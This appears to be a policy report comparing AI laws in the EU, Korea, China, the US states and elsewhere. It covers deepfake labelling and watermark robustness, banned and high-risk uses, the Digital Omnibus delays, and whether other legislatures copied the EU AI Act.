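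In the EU, the best available indicator is who has promised to comply. A voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, separate from the code for general-purpose models, was published on 10 June 2026. By 18 November it had 266 signatories, 103 of which had signed the section for providers (European Commission, 2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, which had refused to sign the code for general-purpose models. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) presents the code as consistent with labelling that Meta announced in February 2024. Meta may have signed this code partly because it was close to the company's existing policy. xAI, Midjourney and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, are not among the signatories.

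Before the European duties applied, independent tests found poor compliance with similar voluntary promises. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators in 2025 and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% and visible deepfake labels in 18%. In October 2025 the publication Indicator reported that Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube had correctly labelled about 30% of 516 AI-generated test posts. That month The Washington Post uploaded a marked video from OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed anything about the video's origin, and viewers had to open the description to see it.

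These results are a baseline and do not measure the effect of the new laws. The platform tests do show that a platform can discard or ignore a mark even when the generator applied it correctly, a problem Article 50 does not solve.

### Do the marks survive?

Metadata is often lost unintentionally when a platform compresses a video or a user takes a screenshot. China nevertheless requires metadata as the hidden mark and only encourages watermarks. Yu acknowledges that watermarks are more robust but says many small platforms lack the technical ability to handle them.

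According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, signatories to the EU code commit to using both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, and must forbid their users from intentionally removing the metadata. The signature lets software detect tampering with the metadata but can't prevent someone from deleting the metadata altogether.

Watermarks survive ordinary editing, such as cropping and compression, much better than deliberate attack. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao and colleagues (2024) added random noise to watermarked images and had a generative model reconstruct them. Against RivaGAN, one of the most resilient of the four methods tested, this removed 93–99% of the watermarks, while ordinary edits and other simple attacks removed no more than 3%. The reconstructed images still looked much like the originals.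 Newer watermarks may resist this attack better.

A forger can also avoid the mark by running an open-weight model on their own computer and switching off the code that adds it. The EU rules require providers of open-source systems to include marking, but regulators can't police every modified copy. Labelling therefore works best against careless or casual deception. It can help a forger slightly if people come to assume that anything without a label is real.

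A fact-checker who doesn't know which tool made a clip may have to try each company's detector. The European Commission requires detection tools to be interoperable as far as technically feasible, but IPTC says that no current method is effective, reliable, robust and interoperable all at once. Some companies are converging on shared tools. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in Google's work on transparency tools, which includes its SynthID watermark. Signatories to the EU code have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together or to add to each file a public signpost that shows which detector to use.

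## Bans, high-risk uses and impact assessments

The EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI outright. It allows others, which it classes as high-risk, if the companies involved test, document and supervise the system. Some organisations must also carry out an impact assessment, a written study of whom the system could harm and how they would prevent it. The bans already apply, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk duties less than a week before they were due to take effect.

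### Practices the EU bans

Article 5 of the AI Act originally banned eight practices:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques in a harmful way;
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in a harmful way;
- social scoring, meaning rating people on their behaviour or personality and then treating them badly for unrelated or disproportionate reasons;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile of them;
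- scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build a recognition database;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to deduce traits such as race, religion or political opinions;
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, except in cases such as a search for a missing person.

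Most of these bans depend on conditions. The ban on manipulation, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An advertisement that persuades people to buy shoes they don't need would normally be legal. The Commission published guidelines on Article 5 in February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that these guidelines are non-binding and that authorities must judge each case on its facts.

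A company that breaks one of the EU AI Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). That is more than double the maximum fine for breaching the duties on general-purpose models.

### The new bans on sexual images

The Digital Omnibus added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). One covers AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. The Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus did not change Article 5. Political groups in the European Parliament and several governments proposed the additions, according to the Future of Privacy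 Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets different tests for the companies that supply a system (providers) and those that use it (deployers). A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to make such material, or if the system foreseeably and repeatedly does so without significant technical modification and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material, so an accidental image doesn't count.

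An app sold for undressing people in photographs is therefore illegal whatever filters it has, but a general image generator is legal if its provider trains it to refuse such requests, filters its output and responds when users get round the filters. The preamble allows for differences in how companies release their systems, including open-source releases. These differences matter because a company can fix a model on its own servers but not a copy that someone has already downloaded.

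Korea's AI Basic Act contains no list of banned uses. After xAI's Grok began turning ordinary photographs into sexual images in January 2026, Lee (2026) pointed out in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the act would require only a label on the results. Korean criminal law separately punishes people who make sexual deepfakes. Korea and the EU forbid much of the same conduct, but Korea relies on prosecuting the person who makes the image, while the EU can now also fine the company that supplied the tool.

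### 127 bans, mostly on uses

Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and found 127 provisions that prohibit something. Of these, 90 prohibit a use, such as scraping faces; 24 prohibit a capability, such as a system's ability to copy itself; and 13 prohibit an outcome. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with only a fifth of the bans on capabilities. The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India together have 19 of the 24 capability bans.

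Campaigners for an international agreement on AI "red lines" mostly want limits on capabilities, because a developer can test for a capability before releasing a model, while an authority can usually enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has misused the system. They would find little national law to build on. The sample contains one ban concerned with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive cyberattacks, and no ban in it defines a level of capability at which it takes effect.

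Governments have written very different rules on loss of control over AI, and the four below have no trigger or threshold in common. The UAE's ethics principles oppose AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. New South Wales asks for a working kill switch and limits on self-replication. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's Code of Practice commits developers not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable.

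Of the 127 bans, 56% include no way to detect a breach. Of the bans that do include one, more than half rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14%, or about eight bans, identify an outside monitor, such as a certification body in Dubai. Absolute bans lack a detection method more often than conditional ones (27 of 39), because many are in criminal statutes or ethics charters that depend on someone complaining.

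These figures probably exaggerate the problem in the EU. Schwab and colleagues coded each provision separately, so they could miss a supervisor whose powers appear elsewhere in the same law. For instance, they note that no ban names the EU's AI Office as its monitor, but the Omnibus gives that office power to investigate many systems built on general-purpose models, and this power extends to the bans. The criticism is fairer for ethics charters, which usually have no enforcement chapter.

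### The EU's high-risk list

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a lift or a medical device. Or its intended use can appear in a list of eight areas, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*:

- biometrics, including emotion recognition where it is legal;
- critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and road traffic;
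- education, including admissions and exam monitoring;
- employment, from recruitment to dismissal;
- essential services, including public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, and emergency calls;
- law enforcement;
- migration, asylum and border control;
- courts and elections.

Several high-risk entries cover uses that fall just outside a ban. For example, police can't predict from a profile alone that someone will offend, but a tool that also uses other evidence is legal and classed as high-risk.

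A system on the list is exempt from the duties if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence a decision. Under the European Commission's *Employment* guidance, software that schedules interviews is exempt, as is software that checks a lawyer's membership number against the official register. A program that shortlists candidates isn't exempt, even if recruiters can override it. A system that profiles people is never exempt, so a background-checking tool that gives each applicant a risk score is always high-risk.

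Most duties fall on the provider. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, check its training data for bias and gaps, write technical documentation, record the system's operation automatically, and design the system to be accurate, secure and open to human oversight. For most uses in the eight areas, the provider checks its own compliance before sale.

Deployers have a shorter list of duties under Article 26. According to Freshfields, employers must assign trained staff with the authority to oversee the system, use relevant and representative input data where they control it, and keep logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

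Fewer organisations must assess the impact on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, who will oversee the system and how people can complain, then send the results to the authorities. The duty applies to a state university that uses AI to select students but not to a supermarket chain that uses it to select cashiers.

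### Similar lists in other countries

Korea's AI Basic Act lists ten areas of "high-impact" AI. The list overlaps with the EU's on hiring, loans, public services, school assessment, energy, water, transport and biometric analysis in criminal investigations. It has separate entries for healthcare and nuclear facilities, but omits asylum, courts and elections, which the EU's list includes.

Companies that develop high-impact AI or provide services with it must manage risks, protect users, arrange human supervision and publish their main measures. They must also "make an effort" to assess the impact on people's rights, and public bodies are to favour products that have had such an assessment. This assessment duty is much weaker than the one in Article 27, although it covers more private companies.

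South Korea's AI Basic Act is in force, but Lee argues that the meaning of "high-impact" is still unclear because officials decide it from broad factors, such as how widely a system is used and how serious the risk is. Ministry guidelines fill in much of the detail, but Eichen notes in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that they aren't legally binding.

Colorado's 2024 AI act covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions about education, employment, lending, insurance, healthcare, housing, legal services or essential public services. The EU's rules have close equivalents for all of these except housing and legal services. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and most deployers had to complete an impact assessment every year.

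Little of this can be relied on as a description of Colorado's law today. In August 2025, legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center lists Colorado, with Utah and Texas, among the states whose AI laws had been rolled back or narrowed by July 2026. The Center attributes these changes to President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, but the order can't fully explain Colorado's case because the postponement came first.

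**Brazil.** Bill 2338/2023 would ban uses that carry "excessive" risk, such as social scoring by public authorities, and regulate a list of high-risk uses that includes recruitment, education, public services, policing and border control. Developers or deployers of high-risk systems, depending on their role, would have to carry out an "algorithmic impact assessment". The Senate approved the bill in December 2024, but it had not become law by the end of July 2026.

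Chile's AI bill, before its legislature since 2024, would require both providers and deployers to carry out evaluations. One expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government's revised text closely follows the EU AI Act, and that academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 hasn't supported the bill. Kenya's 2026 bill, which also hasn't passed, would give providers some of the most demanding duties in the sample.

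**Vietnam and Kazakhstan.** Both countries passed general AI laws in late 2025. The laws took effect in early 2026, months before the EU's high-risk rules were originally due to apply. Vietnam's law sorts systems into high, medium and low risk. It lets the government decide which systems are high-risk and requires providers to have those systems checked for conformity before use. Kazakhstan's law also grades systems by risk, puts duties on their owners and operators, and bans several practices on the EU's list, including harmful manipulation and social scoring. Neither law relies mainly on a fundamental-rights assessment like the EU's.

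Other governments have borrowed the idea of a high-risk tier much more readily than the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction in their sample that had adopted the EU's general-purpose model category by name. A list of sensitive uses is easier to adopt because every country already has regulators for banks, schools and hospitals.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

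Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores CVs and ranks candidates. A private retailer with 400 employees uses it to decide whom to interview, and its recruiters can overrule the ranking.

| | EU | Korea | Colorado, 2024 text | Brazil, Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tool covered? | Yes | Yes, if it significantly affects people's rights | Yes, if it is a substantial factor in the decision | Yes |
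| Software company | Risk management, data checks, documentation, logging | Risk management, user protection, human supervision, records | Reasonable care against discrimination; information for the retailer | Testing, documentation and risk controls |
| Retailer | Trained oversight, suitable data, logs, notices | Probably nothing, as a mere user | Reasonable care and a risk-management programme | Oversight and risk controls |
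| Impact assessment | Not required of this retailer | Software company must make an effort | Required of the retailer every year | Required, according to each company's role |
| Rejected applicant | Notice, and an explanation of the tool's part in the decision | Explanation where reasonably possible, as a general principle | Notice, reasons, correction of data and an appeal | Explanation and human review |
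| Status | Applies from 2 December 2027 | In force; grace period on fines | Since narrowed | Bill |

All four texts cover the tool, but the retailer's obligations under each are very different. Colorado's original act would have required the retailer to study the tool for bias every year. The EU requires the retailer to supervise the tool and give notices but not to carry out an impact assessment, although data-protection law may require a separate one. Korea's act probably treats the retailer as a user, which leaves the duties with the software company.

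The recruiters' power to overrule the ranking makes little difference to how the EU classifies the system. Under draft Commission guidelines, human involvement does not by itself change a system's classification, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. This is sensible, since a recruiter with 2,000 applications may never open the CVs at the bottom of the ranking.

Small changes to the tool can change its legal category in the EU. If it only sorted CVs into a searchable database, it would be exempt. If it also judged candidates' emotions from their faces in video interviews, it would probably be illegal, because the Commission's guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace. The high-risk rules don't cover applicants who use AI to improve their own CVs.

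### What the Digital Omnibus changed

| Subject | Original AI Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in the eight areas | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Banned practices | Eight | Ten |
| Staff training ("AI literacy") | Companies had to ensure a sufficient level, as far as they could | Companies must support training but need not guarantee any level |
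| Safety components | Broad definition | Excludes AI used only for things like convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people |
| Machinery | High-risk duties applied directly | Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028 |
| Fundamental-rights assessment | Had to complement any data-protection assessment | Can reuse or refer to parts of that assessment |

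The Omnibus keeps all eight high-risk areas, the deployers' duties in Article 26, the original bans and the main duties for general-purpose models. Companies that claim an exemption from the high-risk rules must still register their system, though with less information. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had permission to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission beyond those providers.

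The postponement can also permanently exempt some systems, because the high-risk rules apply to older systems only if their design changes significantly after the start date. Suppose the software company first sells its ranking tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design. The retailer can keep using the tool, and the company can keep selling identical copies, without meeting the high-risk duties. If the company instead launched the tool in January 2028, the duties would apply from the first day. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whatever their age.

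Sixteen more months of sales will therefore increase the number of systems that may never have to comply. The effect could be small for software that companies update constantly, because a large update can count as a significant change. It could be larger for equipment that stays in use for decades without design changes.

### Retreat or repair

The Omnibus is officially meant to fix a law that nobody was ready to apply. According to its preamble, late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities made compliance more expensive than expected, and the changes keep the level of protection the same. The unchanged high-risk list and the new bans support this account. It is also hard for a company to prove that it meets a requirement when no standard explains how and there is no authority to ask.

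Critics can reply that the people these systems assess have lost protection in the meantime. A job applicant rejected in early 2027 will have none of the rights the Act would have given them, and may never gain them if the employer keeps an old system. The preamble justifies the weaker rule on staff training by the burden on companies, especially small ones, rather than by the late standards.

Raposo (2026), by contrast, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU demands too much of high-risk systems. She thinks the Omnibus left this problem unsolved, with changes "more cosmetic than real", and mainly gave the EU more time. Her objection that most of the burden survived is hard to reconcile with the idea of a broad retreat.

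The repair account fits most of the text better, because the EU kept nearly all the duties and moved their dates. However, the old-systems rule and the softer training duty do reduce what the law requires, and a second postponement would make that account much less convincing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, shows that only one of the harmonised standards had appeared by October 2026, so companies could make the same argument for delay again in late 2027.

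Countries that copied the list of high-risk uses from the original EU model still match the EU on that list, but those that also copied the definition of a safety component or the training duty now have stricter rules than the EU itself applies. The argument about readiness may be even stronger for these countries, because few have as many testing bodies or specialist regulators as the EU. A legislature could enact the notices and complaint rights first, since they need little technical infrastructure, and leave product testing until later.

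Lee writes that Korea granted its grace period on fines partly because even the EU was facing delays and partly because companies wanted more time. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98% said they weren't ready to comply. The government was reacting to Europe's visible problems, since it announced the length of the grace period on 12 November 2025, a week before the Commission formally proposed to postpone the high-risk rules.

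Korea eased its AI act by suspending fines for a grace period, though companies must still meet the act's duties. The EU postponed the duties instead and kept its fines. If Korea doesn't extend the grace period, it could begin fining companies in January 2027, almost a year before the EU's rules on hiring tools apply.

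## Did other countries copy the European Union?

Other countries have so far borrowed the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses much more often than its rules for general-purpose models. The spread of EU rules beyond the EU is called the Brussels effect. It is de jure when other legislatures write similar rules into their own laws, and de facto when companies apply EU rules to products they sell elsewhere, although no local law requires it. There is little evidence that companies have changed their models worldwide because of the Act. Some EU lawmakers gave the Brussels effect as a reason to pass the Act quickly, according to Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*.

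Foreign companies may also follow the Act because it applies to them. It covers providers that sell AI systems in the EU from abroad, and some whose systems produce output that people use there. In *EU AI Act*, Greenleaf counts this legal reach as one of four separate "Brussels effects". A Californian company must comply for its French customers, but if it also gives its customers in Texas the same protection, that is the de facto effect.

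### Five conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford developed the theory in a 2012 article and a 2020 book. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted it to AI. They expected companies to apply EU rules elsewhere if five conditions held:

- **A large market.** Companies must lose more by leaving the EU than by complying. The EU made up at least 15% of the world AI market by their estimate.
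- **Capacity to regulate.** Officials need the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
- **Strict rules.** EU law must be stricter than other laws on at least one point, or companies would have nothing to change.
- **Customers who stay.** A company can move its headquarters, but it can't move European consumers to another market. Sales must also hold up if compliance makes the product dearer or less useful.
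- **Products that are costly to vary.** Selling one version everywhere must be cheaper than maintaining a separate version for Europe.

The usual example of EU rules spreading abroad is the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which took effect in 2018. According to research that Siegmann and Anderljung cite, 58% of popular websites gave American users both the right to have their data deleted and the right to take it elsewhere. Six countries, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand, had also adopted similar rules. Even in data protection, the source of a rule can be hard to identify. Some scholars give much of the credit for the spread of earlier EU privacy rules to Convention 108, a Council of Europe treaty that had influenced the EU's own law.

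The fifth condition comes down to a calculation. A company that stays in Europe has already paid to develop a compliant product. It gains by selling that version elsewhere if, for sales outside the EU:

revenue from the EU version − cost of applying EU rules there > revenue from a separate version − its own compliance costs − cost of maintaining two versions

Suppose a company could earn €100 million outside Europe from an AI product without the EU's safeguards, and no other country's rules add to its costs. With the safeguards, the product would earn €97 million there, because they put some customers off, and applying them would cost €2 million, leaving €95 million. If maintaining two versions costs €8 million, selling the one without safeguards outside Europe leaves €92 million, so the company sells the EU version everywhere. If maintaining two versions costs €1 million, doing so leaves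 €99 million, and only Europeans get the safeguards.

The cost of a second version depends largely on how early in development it must differ from the first. A company can add a notice to a chatbot for European users just before release. If it had to train a second model on different data, it would pay for the most expensive stage twice.

### The 2022 predictions

Siegmann and Anderljung applied this reasoning to each part of the Commission's 2021 proposal. Most of their predictions about companies still can't be tested, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties.

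| Part of the proposed Act | Prediction in 2022 | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Companies might change products worldwide if the ban reached recommendation algorithms; effect on foreign laws unclear | Kazakhstan has a similar ban; effect on companies unproven |
| Bans on social scoring and live facial recognition | Little effect on companies; effect on foreign laws unclear | Kazakhstan bans social scoring, and a Brazilian bill would ban it for public authorities |
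| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | Companies likely to comply worldwide | Untested; duties start in August 2028 |
| Hiring and worker management | Worldwide compliance plausible | Untested; duties start in December 2027 |
| Biometrics and legal software | Worldwide compliance possible | Untested; duties start in December 2027 |
| Mostly local uses, such as policing, schools and credit scoring | Worldwide compliance unlikely | Untested; duties start in December 2027 |
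| High-risk requirements as a model for foreign laws | Copying possible, and perhaps the Act's most important effect | Partly right: many similar lists, fewer similar duties |
| General-purpose models | Worldwide compliance likely for some, depending on the final text | Partly supported: at least one developer uses the same public framework for the EU and California |
| Notices for chatbots and deepfakes | Worldwide use likely for some; influence on foreign laws unclear, partly because California had acted first | Similar laws are common, but California and China had early rules; too soon to judge companies |

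Their predictions about countries have held up fairly well. They thought the US federal government was unlikely to copy the Act, and Congress still has no general statute on AI safety. They thought China might borrow from the EU but noted that China had started regulating recommendation algorithms before Europe did. They also thought EU rules could reach some American states. Colorado's 2024 act came closest, with a list of sensitive uses much like the EU's, but the state has since narrowed it.

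They did not foresee Korea's choice of a compute threshold. They considered a "Washington effect" unlikely because the United States would probably not write stricter rules than the EU, but Korea set its threshold at the American figure, which is ten times the EU's and therefore covers fewer models. Strictness helps a rule spread through companies, because a company that meets the strictest standard often meets the others too. But a legislature that wants to regulate lightly may prefer to copy the weaker rule.

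### Can companies comply only in Europe?

Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether AI companies can follow different rules in different markets. Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argued in April 2026 that most of them can. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt their systems for storing data and recording consent, and then had little reason to keep weaker systems for other countries. Much of what the AI Act changes, however, is the documentation around a model. A provider can give European customers a full risk assessment and everyone else the legal minimum at little extra cost, because the model is the same.

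Christoph made an exception for the most advanced general-purpose models, because EU rules might eventually require changes to the models themselves. He thought those rules could affect what companies do only if the EU specified them early enough.

Iradukunda, writing for the ILINA Program in October 2025, argued that the Code of Practice would set a worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it. On this view, the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and customising a model for each market would cost too much.

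Each argument fits some of the Code's measures better than others. One test of a model's ability to help with weapons is relevant wherever the developer sells the model. Protecting the model's weights from theft protects people everywhere. But the developer can send incident reports only to Brussels, switch on a filter only for European users, or release a model elsewhere before finishing its European paperwork. The Code's influence on testing and security should therefore spread more easily than its influence on reporting.

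A measure that companies apply everywhere is evidence of EU influence only if they adopted it because of the Code. Leading developers tested for dangerous abilities before the Code existed. The best evidence would be a safeguard that a company introduced for the Code and then applied in every market.

The format of the paperwork could also affect how far it spreads. An earlier article by Christoph, *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (2026), described a compliance team choosing between a package for Europe alone and one that other regulators could also use. He wanted the AI Office to require a standard summary of each evaluation, covering the version tested, the testers' access, their methods for drawing out the model's abilities, and the hazards they assessed. A regulator in Tokyo could then judge the evidence without repeating the test. If the reports were free-form, each country might design its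 own template, and the same team might have to prepare five packages.

This argument is strongest for countries that import most of their AI. As Christoph acknowledges, a country that wants its own AI industry may prefer a separate domestic check, even a more expensive one, because it builds local expertise. Delay also matters, because companies that have spent years on separate compliance systems for each country will find them costly to merge.

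### What companies have done

A company may write one document for several markets, as OpenAI did with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) announced the framework on 28 May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. The document serves as both the safety framework that California requires and the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU Code.

OpenAI's shared framework covers all four risks that the Code requires every signatory to examine, including harmful manipulation. California's law doesn't require developers to address most manipulation, so the EU is the most likely reason the framework covers it. But OpenAI says its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks. The shared framework is therefore good evidence that EU rules affected what OpenAI publishes, but weaker evidence that they changed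 its models.

California law influenced Anthropic's equivalent at least as much as EU law did. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet California's SB 53, which was about to take effect. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes it as the company's compliance framework for "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains a separate, voluntary document. When one framework satisfies several laws, its existence alone doesn't show which law shaped it.

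European influence is clearer in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for smaller developers that draws mainly on the safety chapter of the EU Code and secondarily on developers' existing policies. METR placed it in the public domain, so a company anywhere could adopt European terms by filling in the blanks, though it is unknown how many have done so.

Signatures to the EU's AI Code of Practice are weaker evidence, because a company can sign to make compliance easier in Europe without promising anything to customers elsewhere. At least nine of the 21 companies on the European Commission's list of full signatories are American or Canadian. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* (2025).

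In a Thomson Reuters Foundation dataset of almost 3,000 companies, nearly half of those that mention the AI Act in their public disclosures have headquarters outside the EU, more of them in the United States than in any other non-EU country. This is weaker evidence of global influence than the Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* suggests, because many of these companies presumably sell in Europe and have to consider the Act anyway. A company can also mention a law in its annual report as a business risk without changing any product.

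Large companies have also sometimes accepted a delay or a gap in Europe rather than change a product for everyone. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back several new features from the EU, including its Apple Intelligence tools, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. A month later Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models there because of regulatory uncertainty. Both decisions came before any of the AI Act's duties applied, so they are not evidence of that law's effects.

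### What other legislatures borrowed

Norway is incorporating the AI Act into its own law, according to *Burying the Brussels Effect*, a survey by the Washington think tank CEPA. This is the most complete adoption outside the EU, but Norway already adopts most of the EU's single-market law as a member of the European Economic Area (EEA). Its decision is therefore weak evidence of whether governments outside the EEA find the Act attractive.

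Switzerland has no such obligation and has declined to copy the Act. It plans to implement the Council of Europe's AI treaty through targeted changes to existing laws, while keeping its rules compatible enough with the EU's to avoid penalising Swiss companies. Swiss companies that sell AI in the EU must follow the Act there anyway. A Swiss copy would mainly add duties for companies that sell only in Switzerland, which probably makes copying less urgent.

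Elsewhere, governments have borrowed parts of the Act:

| Country | What resembles the EU's rules | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | Two AI laws that echo the EU's approach, according to CEPA | No definition of general-purpose AI |
| Brazil | A bill with banned and high-risk uses | Not yet law |
| Chile | A bill that one expert described as closely following the Act | Not yet law; the new government hasn't supported it |
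| Korea | A list of sensitive uses, and a similar exception for artistic works | American compute threshold; no mandatory outside check before launch; much smaller fines |
| Vietnam | Risk tiers, with conformity checks before high-risk systems go into use | The government decides which systems are high-risk |

The EU's list of sensitive uses appears in many other jurisdictions' rules, but its rules for general-purpose models have spread much less. Many governments define general-purpose AI or a related class such as generative AI, but among the other jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues mapped, only Korea uses a compute threshold as the EU does. Timing probably explains part of the difference, because negotiators agreed the chapter on general-purpose models more than two years after the Commission published its high-risk list.

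Similar lists are only moderate evidence of copying. Any government looking for decisions in which a faulty computer system could seriously harm someone would probably think of hiring, loans and policing. Korea's exception for artistic works is stronger evidence, because it resembles the EU's in an unusual detail.

### Citations and shared wording

Drafting papers can show whether officials consulted the EU's text. Canada's government wrote in a March 2023 companion document to its AI bill that the bill's risk-based approach should align with international norms, including the EU AI Act, the OECD's principles and an American risk-management framework. This is good evidence that the EU influenced the bill, though not that it was the only influence. The bill later lapsed, so it never became law. Korea's ministry also mentioned the EU when it explained its compute threshold, but chose the American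 number.

Software can search for shared wording by splitting two laws into short sequences of words, discarding stock legal phrases and counting the remaining sequences that appear in both. This would work well for California and New York. For Brazil, Korea or Vietnam, researchers would first have to translate the laws, and the translators' choices would affect the count. Schwab and colleagues counted cross-references, but that can't replace a search for shared wording because it includes only cases where one text names another in its operative part.

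### Why few countries copied the whole Act

Several scholars say the Act's design makes it hard to copy. Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin, quoted by CEPA, describes it as a "patchwork" of product-safety audits, fundamental-rights tests and voluntary codes. Other governments would find it hard to fit that combination into their own legal systems, but they could much more easily copy a list of high-risk uses on its own.

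Cost is another likely reason. The Commission estimated that the proposed rules would add 6–10% to investment in high-risk systems, and a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17%. Providers can check their own compliance for most uses on the high-risk list, and most other software has no such duty, so CEPA exaggerates the burden when it argues that start-ups would have to pay auditors and produce thick files before launching anything. Still, a government that hopes to build an AI industry may see little reason to impose even the lower estimated cost.

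The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* instead criticizes the AI Act for covering too little. It examined nine kinds of malicious use and found that the Act dealt extensively with only one, state surveillance and oppression. Four were partly covered, including fraud and cyberattacks. Bioweapons, deliberately created rogue AI, autonomous weapons and the concentration of power had little or no direct coverage. Other EU laws can fill many of these gaps, but a country that copied only the AI Act would not get those laws.

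Some of this is now out of date, because the Omnibus has added bans on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material. The institute also gives little weight to the Code of Practice, which covers help from the largest models with biological weapons. Its broader claim, that a law must cover the worst risks before others will copy it, is hard to reconcile with what Korea did. Korea borrowed the parts of foreign laws that suited light regulation and left out the bans, which are among the EU's strongest protections.

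The institute also reports that some people in India are interested in the Act's risk-based approach and human oversight, while some South African civil society groups warn against following European digital rules uncritically. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) summarises an argument by Marco Almada and Anca Radu that product-safety law is a poor tool for protecting fundamental rights. If they are right, wider copying of the Act could spread its weaknesses along with its protections.

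### California and China as alternative models

For rules on frontier models, copying from California is better documented than copying from the EU. New York rewrote its law to follow California's, and Illinois modelled much of its act on both. The GW Regulatory Studies Center nevertheless argues that the three laws together are moving American regulation towards a structure comparable to the EU AI Act. It also expects many frontier developers to apply the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as many companies did with the GDPR.

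The two systems are similar at a general level, since both define the technology they cover, identify who is responsible, and require reports of serious incidents. But the center itself traces the federal draft of June 2026 to the American tradition of product-safety law, and describes the EU Act as following a standard product-safety template. Legislators on both sides could therefore have reached similar structures from their existing legal traditions. The details of the state laws, such as the 10^26 threshold and the shared clauses, come from American texts.

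Other countries could also borrow from China, which regulated recommendation algorithms and synthetic media before the EU's rules took effect. Siegmann and Anderljung thought Chinese rules might appeal to governments that share the Communist Party's regulatory aims, or spread through the products of Chinese companies. Among the laws compared here, India's labelling system is the closest to China's, though India may have developed it independently.

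Crum proposes a theory, "experimentalist governance", that allows for all these sources. In this theory, governments face the same uncertain problem, try different rules, watch one another's results and copy selectively. No single government sets the standard, and those that start with different policies may never fully converge. Korea fits this description well, with its European-style list of uses, American compute threshold and low fines.

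The theory explains the mixture better than a strong Brussels effect does, but it is harder to disprove because almost any partial borrowing would fit. A better test is whether governments change their rules after seeing how similar rules work elsewhere. Korea shows early signs of this, having granted a grace period on fines partly because of the EU's delays. Stronger evidence will come once the high-risk rules have been in force for a few years and other governments can see what they cost and whether they prevented harm.

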